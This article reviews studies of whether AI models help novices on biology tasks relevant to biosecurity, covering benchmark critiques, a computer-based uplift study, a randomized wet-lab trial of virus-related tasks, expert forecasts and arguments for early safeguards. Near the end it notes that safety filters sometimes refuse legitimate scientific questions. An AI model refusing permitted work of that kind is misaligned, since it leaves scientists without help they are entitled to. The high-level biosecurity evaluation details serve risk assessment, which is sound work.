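In June 2025, after reviewing the biology tests of eight developers, Epoch AI argued that low scores would be a good sign but that high scores were "highly ambiguous", because such tests almost never capture the complications of real work. It said the tests barely addressed two obstacles: acquiring the physical skills that people learn only by doing experiments, and getting access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed.

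Epoch AI did not think either obstacle eliminated the risk. Many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists do not seem to consider physical skill much more important than other bottlenecks.

The two criticisms are compatible, because expert-level scores could show neither that o1-preview was safe nor that any model was dangerous. Once models match experts on the easier tests, a developer needs a different kind of evidence for either claim.

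### Do the questions cover the steps where novices fail?

Epoch AI doubted that the errors inserted into ProtocolQA's protocols resemble the mistakes people make in practice, and noted that an attacker could just read the correct protocol. A novice is more likely to misunderstand a correct instruction, or carry it out badly, than to follow one with a deliberate error in it.

Tests with similar aims can also disagree. In a comment on the LessWrong critique, the developer of BioLP-Bench reported that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7%. Both tests cannot be equally good guides to how well a model would help someone whose experiment had failed. (The developer added that, to save money, the human baseline for BioLP-Bench came from graduate students.)

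OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. In November 2026 it introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use figures selected for scientific papers may leave these out.

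The UK AI Security Institute came closer to testing what a novice needs. It wrote questions about problems a beginner would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading, and combined photographs with wording a beginner might use. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first outscored experts on these questions in mid-2025. This is better evidence than ProtocolQA that a model could help a novice, but the institute's staff still decided what to photograph and ask, and a real beginner may not notice the contamination.

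### Can a novice get the right answers out of a model?

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, addressed this question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The study took place entirely on computers and used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, including VCT and LAB-Bench.

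Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, attempted longer computational tasks, usually one each. The researchers allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The available models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

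Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists with the internet scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, where they scored 32.5% and novices using models scored 25.3%.

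The comparison with experts has limits. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Only ten novices took the question-based tests, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. On the other hand, people with no scientific training are further from expertise than the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, who have a basic technical background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

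The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices using models scored 42.2%. On the molecular biology test, the figures were 49.2% and 25.3%. Novices could have raised their scores by copying the best model's answers, but they did not know which model that was or when to trust it. About 83% tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

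Novices using a model can score higher than the model does alone, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. The LessWrong critic noticed a more extreme case in OpenAI's cards. GPT-4o had apparently raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, yet OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o by itself scored close to zero. OpenAI may have changed the questions or marking in between, but a person can also help a model by breaking up a problem and asking again.

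So novices can get expert-level answers from a model on written tests, though they miss much of what the model could provide. Copying the model would have been a good strategy in this study because only the answer counted, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to put the answer into practice.

### Is knowledge what holds novices back?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in a hands-on study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies of this question were much shorter or had at most ten participants.

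The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols and no instruction on the equipment, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made cannot replicate by itself. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

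Participants in the model group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models, all without safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, reported these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
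| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The main result was the last row, which counts the people who completed the whole sequence. Five did so with the internet alone and four with models. The models gave no visible advantage, but with so few successes, the trial could not exclude a moderate effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

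There were signs of modest help elsewhere. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and did better at it overall, although the latter difference just missed significance even on a one-sided test. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

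The result surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. They overestimated novices even without AI, which suggests that experts are poor judges of what beginners find difficult and is a reason for caution about their opinions on whether a model would help a novice.

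### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The barrier may be manual skill, though the trial does not establish this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The model group's confidence that the models were helping also fell between the second week and the eighth.

But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task, found that much of the trouble came at a computer, before the hands-on work began. Participants first had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, and only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so the problem seemed to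 be the hands-on work.

Many of the 56 had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. Wrong choices on paper therefore accounted for a large share of the failures. But these 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the figure doesn't show that 41% of everyone would have succeeded with good advice.

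This finding casts doubt on the claim that the models answered as well as experts. Hong and colleagues had picked the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a benchmark about planning this kind of work. But in the trial the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they were much less reliable when a prompt was poor. Benchmark questions are clear and written by experts, whereas a novice may leave out something essential and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

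How much manual skill matters is still disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people often treat very different abilities as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think many people could learn the basic skills, and that these would be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse.

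The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, a task that many had expected to require a mentor, but very few completed the harder tasks in eight weeks. If Jia and colleagues are right that judgement takes longest to acquire, matching experts on written tests is stronger evidence that a model could help a novice, because a good adviser can explain a diagnosis in words more easily than a hand movement.

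### How both studies can be right

The two studies used models of the same generation, including several of the same models, so their results differed mainly because of what participants had to do. In the computer-based study, each additional right answer raised a participant's score. In the laboratory study, one wrong choice of materials could ruin weeks of competent work, and the main measure counted only participants who completed all three core tasks.

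Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that novices can get and use a model's knowledge, which many sceptics had doubted. Their study does not show whether that knowledge would be enough in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues provide evidence that it was not enough in mid-2025, at least within eight weeks, but their trial alone cannot show whether the cause was the novices' lack of skill, bad advice from the model or bad questions from the novices.

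Neither study covers the entire path to a weapon. The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in that it split the work into separate tasks and supplied all the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But it was also harder, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or contact anyone for help, while an attacker might have a year and much stronger motivation.

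Other evidence also shows large gains in written work but uncertain gains in the laboratory. Anthropic reported that novices with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than those written by novices with only the internet. But its small 2024 laboratory pilot, which used an earlier Claude model, found no evidence of uplift. The UK AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. It also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and success at growing cells. The institute gave no success rates or results for a comparison group, so its claim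 is hard to weigh against theirs.

Developers have since released much stronger models than those in either study, such as GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. The forecasters had expected little change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that only 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models by early December 2026, so the best evidence about novices concerns models well over a year old.

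### The case for not waiting

Developers reply that they cannot wait for this evidence. Anthropic describes an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards before laboratory studies had settled whether a model could help a novice.

The history of the 2025 trial supports them. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released two further generations of its largest model. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that started building them only after a trial had shown its model was dangerous would leave that model poorly protected in the meantime.

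The forecasts give a rough idea of the stakes. Before learning the trial's results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of an accident or attack causing an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the forecasters put the chance at 0.7%. Adding even a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of such an outbreak means an expected loss of 100 lives or $1 billion in a year, which would justify a fairly expensive safeguard.

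This is a good argument for safeguards, but it isn't evidence that models help novices. It would hold almost as well if models didn't help them at all, as long as nobody could be sure of that. A company relying on this argument alone would also never have a reason to remove a protection, even though filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. Those refusals will matter more as models become more useful to scientists.

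The METR article proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quick tests on each model in between, and recommends that companies work out in advance which results would require safeguards. This plan assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial shows that it needs to. A company cannot do this once it has published a model's weights, so it would need the evidence before release.
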